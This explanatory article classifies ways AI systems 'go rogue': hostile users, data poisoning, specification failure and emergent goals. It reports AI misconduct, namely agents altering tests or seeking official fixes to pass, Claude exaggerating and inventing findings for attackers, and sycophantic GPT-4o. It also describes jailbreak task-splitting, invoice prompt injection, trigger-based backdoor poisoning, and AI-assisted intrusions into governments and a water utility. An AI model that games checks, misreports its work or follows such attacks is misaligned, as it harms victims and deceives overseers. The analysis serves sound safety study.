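# AI systems "going rogue": distinct kinds of failure and what they mean for policy

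## What does it mean to say that an AI has gone rogue?

"Going rogue" is the popular phrase for an AI system acting harmfully in ways people did not intend, whatever the cause. News outlets often used it in the second half of 2026. Bacon (2026), in *Rogue OpenAI agents targeted three separate US government websites*, applied it to software that had tried to get into the sites of the Education Department, the Commerce Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission. Sabin (2026), in *Rogue AI agents expose internet's frail foundation*, used it for systems that break into computers by methods human hackers already know. In November, Tom's Hardware applied the word "rogue" to an accident in *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*.

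The phrase "gone rogue" can describe both an attempted break-in at a financial regulator and a lost syllabus, which have little in common except that nobody in charge wanted them. It doesn't identify what caused either incident, and people need to know the cause to prevent the next case or decide who is liable for the last one.

### Models, agents and training

An AI model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers that turns an input, usually text, into an output. Developers find these numbers by training the model rather than writing them by hand. A program runs the model on huge collections of examples and repeatedly adjusts the numbers so that the outputs better resemble the examples. Later stages usually add a reward, which is a score given to each attempt at a task. The score may come from a person, another model or a simple automatic check. This method, called reinforcement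 learning, makes high-scoring behaviour more likely and low-scoring behaviour less likely.

Developers choose the training examples and how the model is scored, and they get whatever behaviour those produce. They cannot simply read the trained model's numbers to find out what it will do in a new situation, so they mostly test it.

A plain chatbot only produces text. An AI agent is a model with tools, such as a web browser, a command line or a payment system, and a job that takes many steps. *AI agents are hacking systems without any input from humans* (PBS News, 2026) described agents as systems that "work on their own to handle tasks for humans", which is fair but leaves out the tools. Agents make the news because their tools let a bad command take effect at once, whereas a chatbot's bad text has no effect until somebody acts on it.

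Developers and customers put safeguards around a model, such as filters on its inputs and outputs, standing instructions, and a requirement that a human approve large payments. When developers test a system that might do damage, they run it in a sandbox, a closed computing environment meant to isolate it from the outside world. Sandboxes sometimes fail to contain what is inside them, as one did in July 2026 during testing of several OpenAI models.

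Another common term is misalignment, a mismatch between what a model tends to do and what its developers intend. Because misalignment is a tendency, it can exist for months without harming anybody. A model can also do harm without being misaligned if somebody deceives it.

### Cause, behaviour and harm

Asking whether an AI "went rogue" mixes up the cause of a failure, the behaviour that people observed and the harm that followed. The same harm can have very different causes. *AI Accidents* (Arnold and Toner, 2021), a policy brief from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, illustrates this with two hypothetical blackouts. An electricity company uses software to decide which power stations to run. One day an engineer at the grid operator accidentally puts simulated data showing a massive oversupply into a live feed. The software shuts down several major plants within seconds, causing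 a blackout across the region. The company responds by adding a filter for obviously wrong data. A year later, during a heat wave, the new version runs the turbines too hard in order to profit from high prices. Its algorithm doesn't account for wear, so dozens of turbines fail and there is another blackout. The filter doesn't help because the data is correct this time, and the fault is in the software's incomplete objective.

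Explanations of real accidents also change as investigators learn more. *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) describes the fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in early 2018. Commentators first blamed self-driving cars' brittle vision systems. Later investigations showed that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash. Engineers had switched the brake off because they feared an over-sensitive brake would make the car look bad next to competitors' vehicles.

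People can call an AI system "rogue" when they know, at least in outline, what it did but not why. The Straits Times used the word in the headline *Rogue OpenAI agents covered up tracks after hacking government websites, report says* (2026), but in a photo caption below it, the cybersecurity firm Asymmetric Security said it could not determine whether the cover-up was deliberate.

### One payment, four causes

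Suppose a furniture maker uses an AI agent to buy timber, fabric and screws. The agent reads orders and invoices, checks them against each other and pays suppliers from the company's bank account. One Monday the finance director opens the log and finds this as the last entry:

*Payment complete. $40,000 to account ending 4471. Account holder not in supplier register.*

Nobody in the office recognises the account. That behaviour could have any of four main causes, all of which would produce the same log entry. Each defines a failure type, meaning a class of failures that share a cause.

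A **hostile user** is a person who deliberately directs an AI system to do harm or gets it to ignore its limits. For example, a clerk with access to an AI agent that makes payments might tell it that a new supplier needs its money before noon, that the director has approved the payment and that the register check can wait, when the supplier's account is the clerk's own. A close variant is prompt injection, in which a third party plants the instruction in material that the system reads, such as white text at the foot of an invoice. Prompt injection belongs in the same category because the instruction still reaches the agent while it is working, even though it comes from an outsider.

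Alternatively, suppose the behaviour was in the model before the furniture maker bought it. Months earlier, someone slipped a few hundred fake records into a public collection of invoices that the developer used for training. In each record, an invoice marked "settlement class B" is paid immediately without a check. The model learned that pattern, and on Monday an invoice with those words came in. This is **data poisoning**, which means planting material in training data so that the finished model behaves as the attacker wants. The words on the invoice are not an instruction, and a model with clean training data would have ignored them. There is still an attacker, but the conversations between the staff and the agent show no sign of wrongdoing.

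Now suppose nobody intends harm. The company told the agent to keep overdue invoices at zero, and the software that scores its work counts an invoice as settled once money leaves the bank. The company also let the agent pay any account up to $50,000. A genuine timber invoice arrived without bank details. Asking the supplier for them would have taken three days, by which time the invoice would have been overdue, but an old email thread contained an unverified account number. The agent paid that account and kept its perfect score. This is a **specification failure**, in which the task, reward or permissions do not match what the system's makers or users wanted. It is also reward hacking, which means earning a high score in an unintended way, without doing the task the score should measure.

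In the remaining version, the model practised thousands of long tasks in training, and attempts in which it acquired extra computing capacity tended to score better, whatever the task was. Nobody intended to reward this, but the finished model had a lasting tendency to acquire computing capacity. At the furniture maker, it opened an account with a hosting firm and paid $40,000 in advance, although no order called for this and no trigger phrase set it off. If the company blocked that route, the agent would try others. This is **emergent goal-directed behaviour**, the persistent pursuit of an aim that nobody assigned and that arose from training. One odd payment is very weak evidence of a persistent aim. The evidence would be much stronger if the agent sought computing capacity across many unrelated jobs.

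The finance director cannot tell from the log which of these explanations is correct. Chat histories and incoming documents would show whether the clerk or the white text was responsible, and anyone in the company can read the score and the permissions. But the company has never seen the training data and has only watched the model do one job, so it depends on the developer to determine whether the cause was poisoning or an emergent aim.

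Obeying the clerk and hoarding computing capacity are nearly opposite failures, because in the first the agent does what a person wants when it should refuse, and in the second it does what no person wants. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that work on one can make the other worse. They think many current techniques for aligning AI with human goals plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse of future systems with general intelligence. An agent that reliably follows instructions, for example, will also follow a thief's. They do think that alignment methods without this side effect are possible in principle.

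A single loss can also have more than one cause. The clerk's trick works only if the company has let the agent pay accounts outside the register, so a hostile user and a specification failure both contributed to the loss.

### Ordinary errors

The agent may instead have paid the $40,000 to a stranger because it misread a smudged 1 as a 7. That would be an ordinary error, which falls outside the four types. So does an outage in which the payment service crashes and every supplier waits a week for money. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a safety plan from Google DeepMind, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) call such cases mistakes, meaning that the system causes harm without knowing that its output will do so. Their example is an agent running a power grid that overloads a transmission line because it had no information that the line needed maintenance. They expect standard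 safety engineering, such as testing, to deal with most mistakes of this kind, much as it does with human mistakes.

William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, lost a year of lecture notes along with the deleted syllabus, but later recovered the files through Dropbox, Tom's Hardware reported. His case looks like an ordinary error, and so does the one in SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* (a junction is a Windows feature that makes one folder appear inside another).

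The line between mistakes and specification failures is blurry. If an agent assigned to renumber pages deletes a folder, it may be unclear whether it should have had permission to do so. A rough test is to ask what a more capable system would have done with the same instructions. More skill or better information would prevent a misread digit, so Shah and colleagues count improved capability as a remedy for mistakes. But more skill may make a flawed score more dangerous. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023) argue in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* that the more intelligent a system is, the better it will be at finding ways to get a high score that miss the point of the task.

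### The narrower meaning among specialists

People who study AI risk were classifying failures before "rogue" was an established category. In 2019 Zwetsloot and Dafoe, who did not use the word, described a field that divided risks into misuse, where people use AI unethically or maliciously, and accidents, where the system behaves in unintended ways. They objected that both categories cover only the last step before the harm, and they proposed a third perspective, structure, for the incentives and competitive pressures that make harm likely even if any one person acts differently. Their example is the European railway system of 1914. Its interlocking schedules required fast, all-or-nothing mobilisation, which on one prominent interpretation helped bring on the First World War, although the railways worked as intended. They considered the Uber crash partly structural, since the engineers felt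 pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly considering cuts to their unit. This scheme had no separate category for a model with an aim of its own, which would have counted as an accident.

Hendrycks and colleagues divide catastrophic AI risk into four categories by cause: malicious use (intentional), an AI race (structural), organisational risks (accidental) and rogue AIs (internal). They define rogue AIs as "systems that pursue goals against our interests". Of the four failure types in the furniture maker's case, this definition fits emergent goal-directed behaviour but fits the other three poorly.

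Even so, the technical sense was loose from the start. The same chapter discusses the gaming of flawed scores, which is a specification failure. It also discusses Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that internet trolls taught to write hateful tweets within 24 hours of its release in 2016. In their chapter on malicious use, Hendrycks and colleagues warn that people could create rogue AIs on purpose. They cite ChaosGPT, a 2023 open-source project that bypassed a model's safety filters and instructed the resulting agent to "destroy humanity". Judged by what caused the behaviour, ChaosGPT is a very clear hostile-user case, because the goal was in the instructions.

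The Google DeepMind plan of 2025 sorts risks into four areas, mainly by which actor, if any, has bad intent. In misuse the user is the adversary, and in misalignment the AI system is. Mistakes have no adversary and come from the complexity of the world. Structural risks arise among many people, organisations or AI systems, with no single one at fault. Shah and colleagues note that these areas overlap and do not cover everything. None of the four is named "rogue". The systems that Hendrycks and colleagues had in mind fall under misalignment, which is a broad category in this plan. Its two sources are specification gaming, where a flawed reward or flawed training data encourages the wrong behaviour, and goal misgeneralisation, where the system learns an unintended goal that fits the training data and produces bad results only in new situations.

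A purchasing model would therefore count as misaligned if training had rewarded it for closing invoices by any means, or if it had come to hoard computing capacity. A poisoned model probably would too, since the plan lists incorrect training data among the causes of misalignment. This grouping makes sense for a developer, who can look for all three faults by examining the model. It is less useful to the finance director, who wants to know whether to blame a saboteur, a badly chosen score or something nobody chose.

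Journalists and commentators did not keep to any of these boundaries. Furze (2026), in *Rogue AI*, collected one season's examples of "rogue" agents: models from three large AI labs that had broken into other people's computer systems, an assistant that removed a stranger from a gym waitlist in Australia, and a swarm of open-source agents that took 2,500 personnel records from a government in the Asia-Pacific. He concluded that none of these was rogue AI. Others disliked the phrase itself. Ahmed (2026), in *‘Going rogue’*, quoted the neuroscientist Anil Seth as saying that such language makes control harder.

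Tom's Guide's *AI gone wild* has since presented the popular sense as what experts mean. It says that when safety researchers describe an agent as having "gone rogue", they typically mean specification gaming together with "unexpected pathing", an aggressive shortcut that nobody had ruled out. Its analogy is a navigation app that sends a car through a playground because the driver asked for the fastest way to the airport. This is nearly the opposite of the 2023 definition, because the app's only aim is the one the driver typed in.

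## How do hostile users and poisoned data make an AI system misbehave?

Two of the four failure types start with a person who intends the harm, either a hostile user who directs a trained model or an attacker who poisons a model's training data.

### Getting past a model's refusals

Developers train most commercial models to refuse dangerous requests. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung describe the usual aim as a model that is helpful, harmless and honest, and point out that these qualities can conflict. A jailbreak is an input written to get past a model's refusals. It often exploits this conflict by making a harmful request look like one a helpful assistant should answer.

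The simplest way for a hostile user to make an AI system misbehave is to lie about the purpose of a request. Searching a server for weak passwords is routine work if the server's owner ordered it but a crime if the user is an intruder, and the model usually has only the user's word to go on. A user can also split a harmful task across conversations, asking in one which machines are on a network and in another about known flaws in a piece of software. A security consultant might ask either question, and the model can't tell from either conversation alone that the user plans to combine the answers to do harm.

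Some people avoid the safeguards by using an open-weight model, whose developer has published its trained parameters for anyone to download. People who run their own copy decide which filters to keep, have no account that a company could ban, and can train the model further. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung cite research in which tiny amounts of extra training overwrote a model's safe behaviour. They consider open release the form of deployment most vulnerable to catastrophic misuse, but note that open models help independent safety researchers and that keeping powerful AI in a few hands is also dangerous.

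### A largely automated espionage campaign

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation in which attackers disguised their requests and split them into smaller ones. In mid-September 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, detected a group using its coding agent, Claude Code, to break into other organisations' computers. It judged the group, which it labelled GTG-1002, to be Chinese and state-sponsored. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

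The operators told Claude that they worked for legitimate cybersecurity firms and that it was helping with defensive tests. Their software then divided each attack into small technical jobs, such as scanning a server or checking whether a password worked, and gave the jobs to separate instances of Claude. Each job looked legitimate on its own, and the instances could not see the larger plan.

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. People picked the targets and stepped in to decide whether to move from scouting to breaking in, whether to use stolen credentials, and which data to take. In one typical sequence, Claude spent one to four hours finding a flaw and writing the code to exploit it, and a human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing and approving the work. At its busiest, Claude made several requests per second, far faster than a person could.

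The 80 to 90% figure measures the AI's share of the labour, not its independence. Humans chose the aim and could have stopped the campaign at any approval point, so it is a hostile-user case regardless of how little they typed.

The cover story worked long enough for the group to launch its attacks, but Anthropic eventually detected the sustained activity. It spent the next ten days mapping the operation, banning accounts as it found them and notifying the organisations affected. It also found that Claude had often overstated its results to the attackers and sometimes made them up. Claude reported credentials that did not work and "discoveries" that were already public, so the operators had to check everything. This account is based on Anthropic's own records, which cover only what the group did with Claude and not any work it did with other tools.

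More cases of this kind of hostile use have since been reported. Malpedia, an online catalogue of malware research, lists 37 GTG labels under Anthropic's September 2026 misuse report. A witness before the House Committee on Homeland Security (2026) described another suspected Chinese group that had used an AI agent against Asian technology firms. The agent could map a target and switch between tools on its own.

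### The water utility in Monterrey

On 30 September 2026 a US Senate subcommittee held a hearing called "Rogue AI: Securing the Homeland Against AI Agent Attacks". Kurt Gaudette of the industrial cybersecurity firm Dragos told senators about an attempted attack on a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). A human attacker was behind the attempt from start to finish.

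Dragos' *AI in the Breach* describes how an unknown attacker used Claude and OpenAI's GPT models to compromise several Mexican government organisations between December 2025 and February 2026. Claude planned the intrusions and wrote the tools, while the GPT models processed the stolen data and wrote it up in Spanish. In January the attacker got into the utility's office network and told Claude to gather intelligence there. Claude found a server that connected the office network to the systems monitoring and controlling industrial equipment. The attacker had shown no earlier interest in such systems and had given Claude no background on them. Claude identified the server as a valuable target anyway, read the vendor's documentation and compiled lists of likely passwords. It tried the passwords in bulk, but none worked. Gaudette told the senators that the utility had changed its default credentials.

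Claude was assigned to find out what was valuable on the network, and it picked out a water utility's control systems without being asked to look for them specifically. People buy agents to take this kind of initiative in choosing the means, and here it served an aim that a person had set. The evidence gives no reason to suppose that Claude had plans of its own for the utility.

Dragos examined more than 350 recovered files, most of them malicious scripts that Claude had written. One was a program of 17,000 lines with 49 modules, all built on publicly known techniques. Claude's speed impressed the investigators. When something failed, it revised its tools within hours, while human attackers would traditionally have needed days or weeks. Gaudette told the Senate that AI is "compressing time and lowering the barrier to entry".

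### Why obedience can make misuse easier

Claude was useful to both sets of attackers because it carries out long technical jobs as instructed, which is also why it is useful to a software company. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung ask whether this is an accident or has a deeper cause, starting from an argument by the philosopher Simon Friederich about artificial general intelligence (AGI), hypothetical future AI that surpasses people at virtually all intellectual work. Friederich argues that a fully aligned AGI, by definition, tries to do what its operators want, so it will try to dominate everyone else if that is what they want.

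They don't accept this as a proof, because it depends on whose goals the system shares. If developers could align an AGI with everybody whose interests count, it wouldn't harm any of them on an operator's behalf. The definition of alignment therefore doesn't settle the matter, so they turn to the methods developers actually use.

The case is stronger here because training on human feedback makes a model more helpful and more honest, and both qualities are very useful to criminals. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that a model without them would be much less dangerous, even if nobody had trained it to be harmless. The espionage campaign fits this argument well. Claude's invented findings slowed the attackers down. Honest customers want Anthropic to fix that problem, but fixing it would also help future spies.

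Training for harmlessness makes misuse harder, which is why the spies needed a cover story. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung doubt that it makes misuse hard enough, because users keep finding jailbreaks and no developer has managed to stop them. They see a similar problem with corrigibility, a common goal in AI safety, which means that people can correct a system after building it. Whoever gains control of a corrigible system can also "correct" it towards a bad purpose. A highly capable agent with a firm goal of resisting misuse might be harder to misuse. But they doubt that many people want an assistant that deliberately resists their requests, and such an agent would be hard to correct if its developers had given it the wrong goals.

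They call the result a tradeoff rather than a dilemma. Work on robustness, which aims to keep a model's behaviour stable under hostile inputs, could reduce misuse without making the model more pliable. Their argument is about AGI, and they suggest only that the same tradeoff might exist in a milder form for current systems.

How easily current systems can be misused depends a good deal on whom the model obeys. The furniture maker's agent would be harder to misuse if it followed the company's rule about the supplier register even when a clerk told it not to bother. It would then be more obedient to its owner and less obedient to the person typing. This helps less when the person misusing the system owns it, as with a downloaded open-weight model, or can pass for someone with authority, as the spies did.

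### Prompt injection

A prompt injection comes from someone other than the developer or the user. The user may be honest, and is often the victim.

The attack works because the company's standing instructions, the user's request and the invoice that the agent has just opened all reach the language model in the same form, as text. Training teaches the model to act on some of this text and treat the rest as material to work on, but this learned habit can fail. If the invoice contains a sentence phrased like an order from the finance department, the model may follow it. *Agent Security RFI*, a response to a US government request for information in 2026, contrasts agents, which interpret their inputs and select their own actions, with older software, which executes predefined instructions.

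Royal Hansen, a Google vice president responsible for security engineering, compared prompt injection to SQL injection, an older attack in which somebody types database commands into a web form field meant for, say, a surname. In *Testimony of Royal Hansen*, Hansen (2025) suggested that organisations could adapt some of the old defences, such as cleaning and limiting inputs. The comparison is limited because a programmer can send a database its commands and data separately, so that it never runs a surname as a command, whereas a language model has no equally firm separation. Google automatically generates injections against its own Gemini models and trains the models to ignore them, but Hansen still told Congress that protection needs several layers and is "an ongoing process".

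What an injection can achieve depends on the agent's tools. FDD (2026), a Washington policy institute, similarly argued in a public comment that the ability to act autonomously, more than the underlying model, sets agents apart from other AI applications and makes them uniquely hard to secure.

### How a backdoor gets into a model

Data poisoning happens earlier, during training. In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection, much of it from the public web. In fine-tuning, developers train it further on smaller sets of examples that show how an assistant should behave. An attacker who can add material at either stage can try to plant a backdoor, which is a behaviour that appears only under a specific condition. That condition is usually the presence of a particular word or phrase, called the trigger.

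Suppose an attacker wants a model to produce gibberish whenever it meets a certain odd string of characters. The attacker writes documents that contain ordinary text, then the string, then gibberish, and puts them on websites where developers are likely to collect them. The developer gathers them along with millions of harmless pages, and the model learns that gibberish follows the string. The string hardly occurs anywhere else, so almost nothing in the remaining data weakens the association. The finished model writes normally, and it passes the developer's tests because test designers have no reason to include the string. It produces gibberish only when the string appears in a user's prompt or in a text it reads.

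The same process can attach a trigger to behavior more harmful than gibberish, such as answering dangerous questions that the model would otherwise refuse.

### A few hundred documents

Researchers used to assume that an attacker needed to control a fixed percentage of the training data. This was reassuring because larger models train on more data, so attacking them would take more poisoned documents. An earlier experiment used 0.1%, which for a model trained on 260 billion tokens (words or parts of words) would be about 155,000 documents of 1,680 tokens each.

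*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested the assumption on large language models (LLMs), the kind behind chatbots and most agents. Researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities trained models of four sizes from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion adjustable numbers. The larger models trained on proportionately more text. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents of the gibberish kind into each model's training text. For the two smaller sizes, they also varied the amount of clean text. They trained three models for each combination, 72 in all.

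The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models had seen more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. The measure of success was how much less predictable the models' writing became with the trigger. On the scale used, an increase of 50 already means visibly degraded text, and the increases exceeded 200.

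The pattern held in fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests except when a trigger followed them. The attack's success depended on the number of poisoned examples, and raising the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference. The model still refused when the trigger was absent or when the researchers substituted a similar-looking phrase. They got comparable results with GPT-3.5 Turbo, using OpenAI's commercial fine-tuning service.

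So larger models may be easier to poison, because the attacker's job stays about the same size while the developer has more text to check. But Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor planted in pretraining survives the safety training that commercial models go through afterwards, and they describe earlier findings on this as inconclusive. In a further experiment, continued training on clean text gradually weakened a backdoor. The behaviours they studied were also simple, such as writing gibberish or switching from English to German. The poisoned purchasing model in the furniture maker's case has to recognise a phrase on an invoice and then skip a check in the middle of a long task. These results don't show that a few hundred records would be enough for that.

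### Poison that gets stronger when diluted

Adding clean data made little difference to the attacks that Souly and colleagues studied, and in some circumstances it can help the attacker. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found that some poisoned data had little or no effect alone but created a backdoor when mixed with clean data.

In their main experiment, Clarke and colleagues instructed Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, to answer only in German, and then asked it to continue lists of numbers. Every request came from a user called Michael. The outputs contained only numbers, but earlier research had shown that a model's habits can leave traces in data like this, and that a second model built on the same base can pick them up. They trained a fresh copy of Qwen3-8B on 5,000 of these lists, and it never answered in German. They then trained another copy on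 the same lists plus 100,000 that the normal model had written for other users. This copy answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never when the prompt contained another name or none.

Longer training does not explain the result. When the researchers trained on the poisoned lists alone for just as many steps, they got no German at all, and with twenty times as many poisoned lists they got 4% at most. Nor is the effect peculiar to lists of numbers, as their other experiments showed:

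| What the poisoned examples contained | Trigger | Unwanted behaviour, poison alone | Unwanted behaviour, clean data added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number lists from a German-speaking model | The name Michael | 0% | 72.0% |
| Obsolete 19th-century bird names | The name Michael | 8.1% (answers in a 19th-century persona) | 71.9% |
| Answers that cheat a scoring rule | An instruction that asks for such cheating | 6.7% (misaligned answers) | 15.7% |
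| Handwritten digits wrongly labelled 7 | A white patch in the corner | 9.8% (other digits read as 7) | 60.5% |

Clarke and colleagues offer a simple statistical model as a possible explanation. In a stripped-down version, suppose an AI model gives a weight *a* to the task, continuing a list, and a weight *b* to the trigger, the name Michael. German appears when the weights of the features present add up to 1. Every poisoned example contains both the task and the name, so the data require only that *a* + *b* = 1, and any split between the two fits. Training methods tend to penalise large weights, and in the researchers' model that penalty favours putting the weight on the task. Michael's name then has almost no effect on a request for a short story. Clean examples contain the task but neither the name nor the German, which forces *a* to 0. Then *b* must be 1, so the name alone triggers the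 behaviour.

This account predicts that the clean data must closely resemble the poison and lack the trigger. The results roughly match. Unrelated clean data did not produce the effect by itself, and in the German experiment the effect vanished when the poisoned examples no longer contained the name. But the rule isn't universal, since a different small model, Gemma-3-4b-it, learned to answer in German from 100,000 poisoned lists with no clean data.

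Developers who test data in batches could miss the backdoor. They might train a small model on a suspicious batch, see nothing wrong and approve it, because the backdoor would appear only after the batch joined the rest of the training data. All the language models in these experiments were small, and misaligned answers increased much less than German ones did, so it is unclear how large the danger is for a leading commercial model.

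Screening training data does not guarantee protection against poisoning. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) told a Claude model to write training data that would misalign a small research model and still pass a screen similar to the ones Anthropic uses. Claude succeeded after repeated attempts. However, it could test its data against the screen, which an outside attacker normally could not do, and screening is only one of several defences.

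### Has anyone done this outside a laboratory?

There appears to be no well-documented case in which hidden material in training data caused serious harm through a deployed language model. The trolls who corrupted Microsoft's chatbot Tay came close to this, but they worked in the open, Tay misbehaved for everyone, and the main damage was embarrassment. In cases of hostile use, by comparison, victims have already been named and tools recovered.

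A growing number of demonstrations show that AI models can be poisoned. TechNews' *AI 投毒成本低到嚇人* (2026) describes how Katie Paxton-Fear, a cybersecurity lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University, poisoned an open-weight model in about an hour for less than $100. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), by Microsoft security researchers, explains how poisoned datasets and poisoned copies of models can lead coding agents to run an attacker's code. Some activists hope to go further and make commercial models useless, according to TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini*, though their intent doesn't show that they can do it.

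The lack of cases is weaker evidence than it seems, because a backdoor causes no incident until someone triggers it. Even then, the incident may look like an ordinary error or a badly written instruction, and the people who record it will probably classify it as one.

### What an investigator would find

Conversation logs are the best evidence against a hostile user because they contain the user's instructions, but the right logs can be hard to get. The SANS Institute, a cybersecurity training organisation, points out that in the espionage campaign, the scouting and the writing of attack code took place inside Anthropic's service, so the victims' security teams never saw those stages. Anthropic had the records and could see that many innocent-looking jobs were part of one operation, which no victim could have done. In Monterrey, the evidence came from the attacker's own files, which researchers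 at the firm Gambit Security happened to recover. If the attacker had used an open-weight model on a private machine, no provider would have had logs of the conversations.

In a prompt injection, the attacker's instruction is in something the agent read, such as an invoice, email or web page, while the user's messages look innocent. Investigators therefore need an exact copy of what the agent read. A log that records only "opened invoice" is of little use, and an attacker can edit a web page the next day.

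When a model has been poisoned, even a complete log may contain nothing that looks suspicious. In the furniture maker's case, the trigger, "settlement class B", is visible but looks like accounting jargon. An investigator could start by giving the same documents to a different model. If that model refuses to pay, the fault is more likely to lie in the first model than in the paperwork. The investigator could then change the invoice a little at a time to see when the behaviour stops. Souly and colleagues and Clarke and colleagues tested their models in much this way, comparing prompts that contained the trigger with near-identical ones that did not, but they already knew the trigger, which an investigator would have to guess.

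Beyond that point, only the developer can help. It could search the training data, but only about one token in 620,000 came from the attacker in the largest model that Souly and colleagues poisoned, and the number lists in the German experiment would look harmless even if read one by one. The developer could also look inside the model. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) tracked an internal pattern of activity associated with misaligned behaviour in models trained on mixtures of correct and incorrect data. The pattern became active when 5% of the data was incorrect, whereas tests of the models' answers detected misalignment only at some point between 25% and 75%. This is promising for a developer who knows which pattern to look for, but a backdoor that stays dormant without its trigger may be harder to find.

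A confirmed backdoor does not prove that there was an attacker. In one experiment by Clarke and colleagues, the trigger was an instruction that openly asks for cheating. Developers sometimes include such instructions in training on purpose, so that a model will associate cheating with being asked to cheat and will not do it otherwise. When mixed with clean examples, this precaution more than doubled the rate of misaligned answers whenever the instruction was present. A developer could therefore create a backdoor in its own model by accident. To distinguish such an accident from sabotage, an investigator would need records of where each batch of data came from and who added it.

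## How do badly specified tasks, rewards and permissions cause failures?

A specification failure comes from a gap between what people want and what they measure, ask for or allow. Unlike hostile use and data poisoning, it doesn't require an attacker.

### The goal and the score

Designers want some outcome, U, but train the AI system on a score, R. They can't train on U directly because no program can judge how well each of a million attempts achieves what they really wanted. R is a proxy, a measurable stand-in that usually rises and falls with U. Reinforcement learning makes behavior that raises R more common, whether or not it also raises U.

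Developers usually score coding agents with automated tests, which are small programs that check whether code does what it should. Suppose, for example, that a developer gives an agent a program with a bug. R is 1 if the tests pass, U is 1 if the bug is gone, and each is 0 otherwise. The agent can try to repair the bug, but this is difficult, and the tests pass only 40% of the time. Or it can alter the tests to accept the broken program, which works 95% of the time. Assume that a repair that passes the tests always fixes the bug, and that altering the tests never does.

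| Strategy | Expected R | Expected U |
|---|---|---|
| Repair the bug | 0.40 × 1 = 0.40 | 0.40 × 1 = 0.40 |
| Alter the tests | 0.95 × 1 = 0.95 | 0 |

The score ranks the two strategies in the wrong order. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) defines a misspecified reward as a proxy that doesn't rank a model's outputs in the same order as the true objective.

Now suppose the untrained agent alters the tests in 100 of every 1,000 attempts. Of those, 95 pass, as do 360 of the 900 honest repair attempts. Tampering makes up 10% of all attempts but 21% of rewarded ones. If each round of training shifts the agent's mix of strategies to match the mix among rewarded attempts, tampering reaches 60% of attempts after three rounds and 89% after five. Over those five rounds, the pass rate rises from 46% to 89%, which looks like progress to the developer, but the share of bugs the agent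 actually fixes falls from 36% to 4%.

Real training algorithms use more complicated updates, but they also reinforce tampering as long as it scores better. A reviewer who catches half of the tampering and scores it zero would not change this, because the average score for tampering would be 0.95 × 0.5 = 0.475, which is still higher than 0.40.

Training can only reinforce tampering if the agent sometimes tries it and earns more reward that way than by honest work. On an easy bug that the agent can fix 99% of the time, tampering doesn't earn more. Cheating should therefore be more common on hard problems, and in *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) found that it was. Gui gave leading coding models 20 tasks from three large open-source projects, in a sandbox with no network connection and no copy of the answers. Nearly every model still searched for the official fix, typically after an honest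 attempt had stalled, and more models tended to do so on harder problems. Gui thinks the models learned this in earlier training environments where developers had accidentally left the answer accessible.

A better score would help, but there are limits to how good a score can get. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse and colleagues (2022) call a proxy score unhackable if raising it can never lower the true objective. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) summarises their proof as showing that, in any environment, the only unhackable proxies are trivial ones, such as a score that rates all behaviour the same. The proof covers every behaviour that is possible in principle, so it doesn't mean that every score will fail in practice. In an earlier experiment that Skalse and colleagues describe, optimising deliberately flawed scores led to reward hacking in five of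 nine settings. They also illustrate how suddenly it can happen, with the proxy and the true objective rising together at first, before the true objective collapses while the proxy keeps rising.

### Measuring the gap

Researchers can't observe U directly either, so they approximate it with a stricter check that doesn't affect the agent's score. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained four small open-weight models against a leaky test checker and kept a strict one for auditing.

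*SpecBench* (2026) applies the idea to large programming jobs. The agent gets a written description and a set of visible tests that try each feature separately. Hidden tests then combine the features, as a real user would. Every leading agent passed nearly all of the visible tests but did worse on the hidden ones, and the gap grew by 28 percentage points for each tenfold increase in the size of the code. The gap may not all be due to cheating, because an agent can also fail the hidden tests by being careless or not very good. That may be why smaller models had larger gaps.

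### A bad reward: the flattering GPT-4o

Specification can go wrong in the reward used to train a model, the instructions a user gives it or the permissions it has while working. OpenAI had a problem with the reward in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

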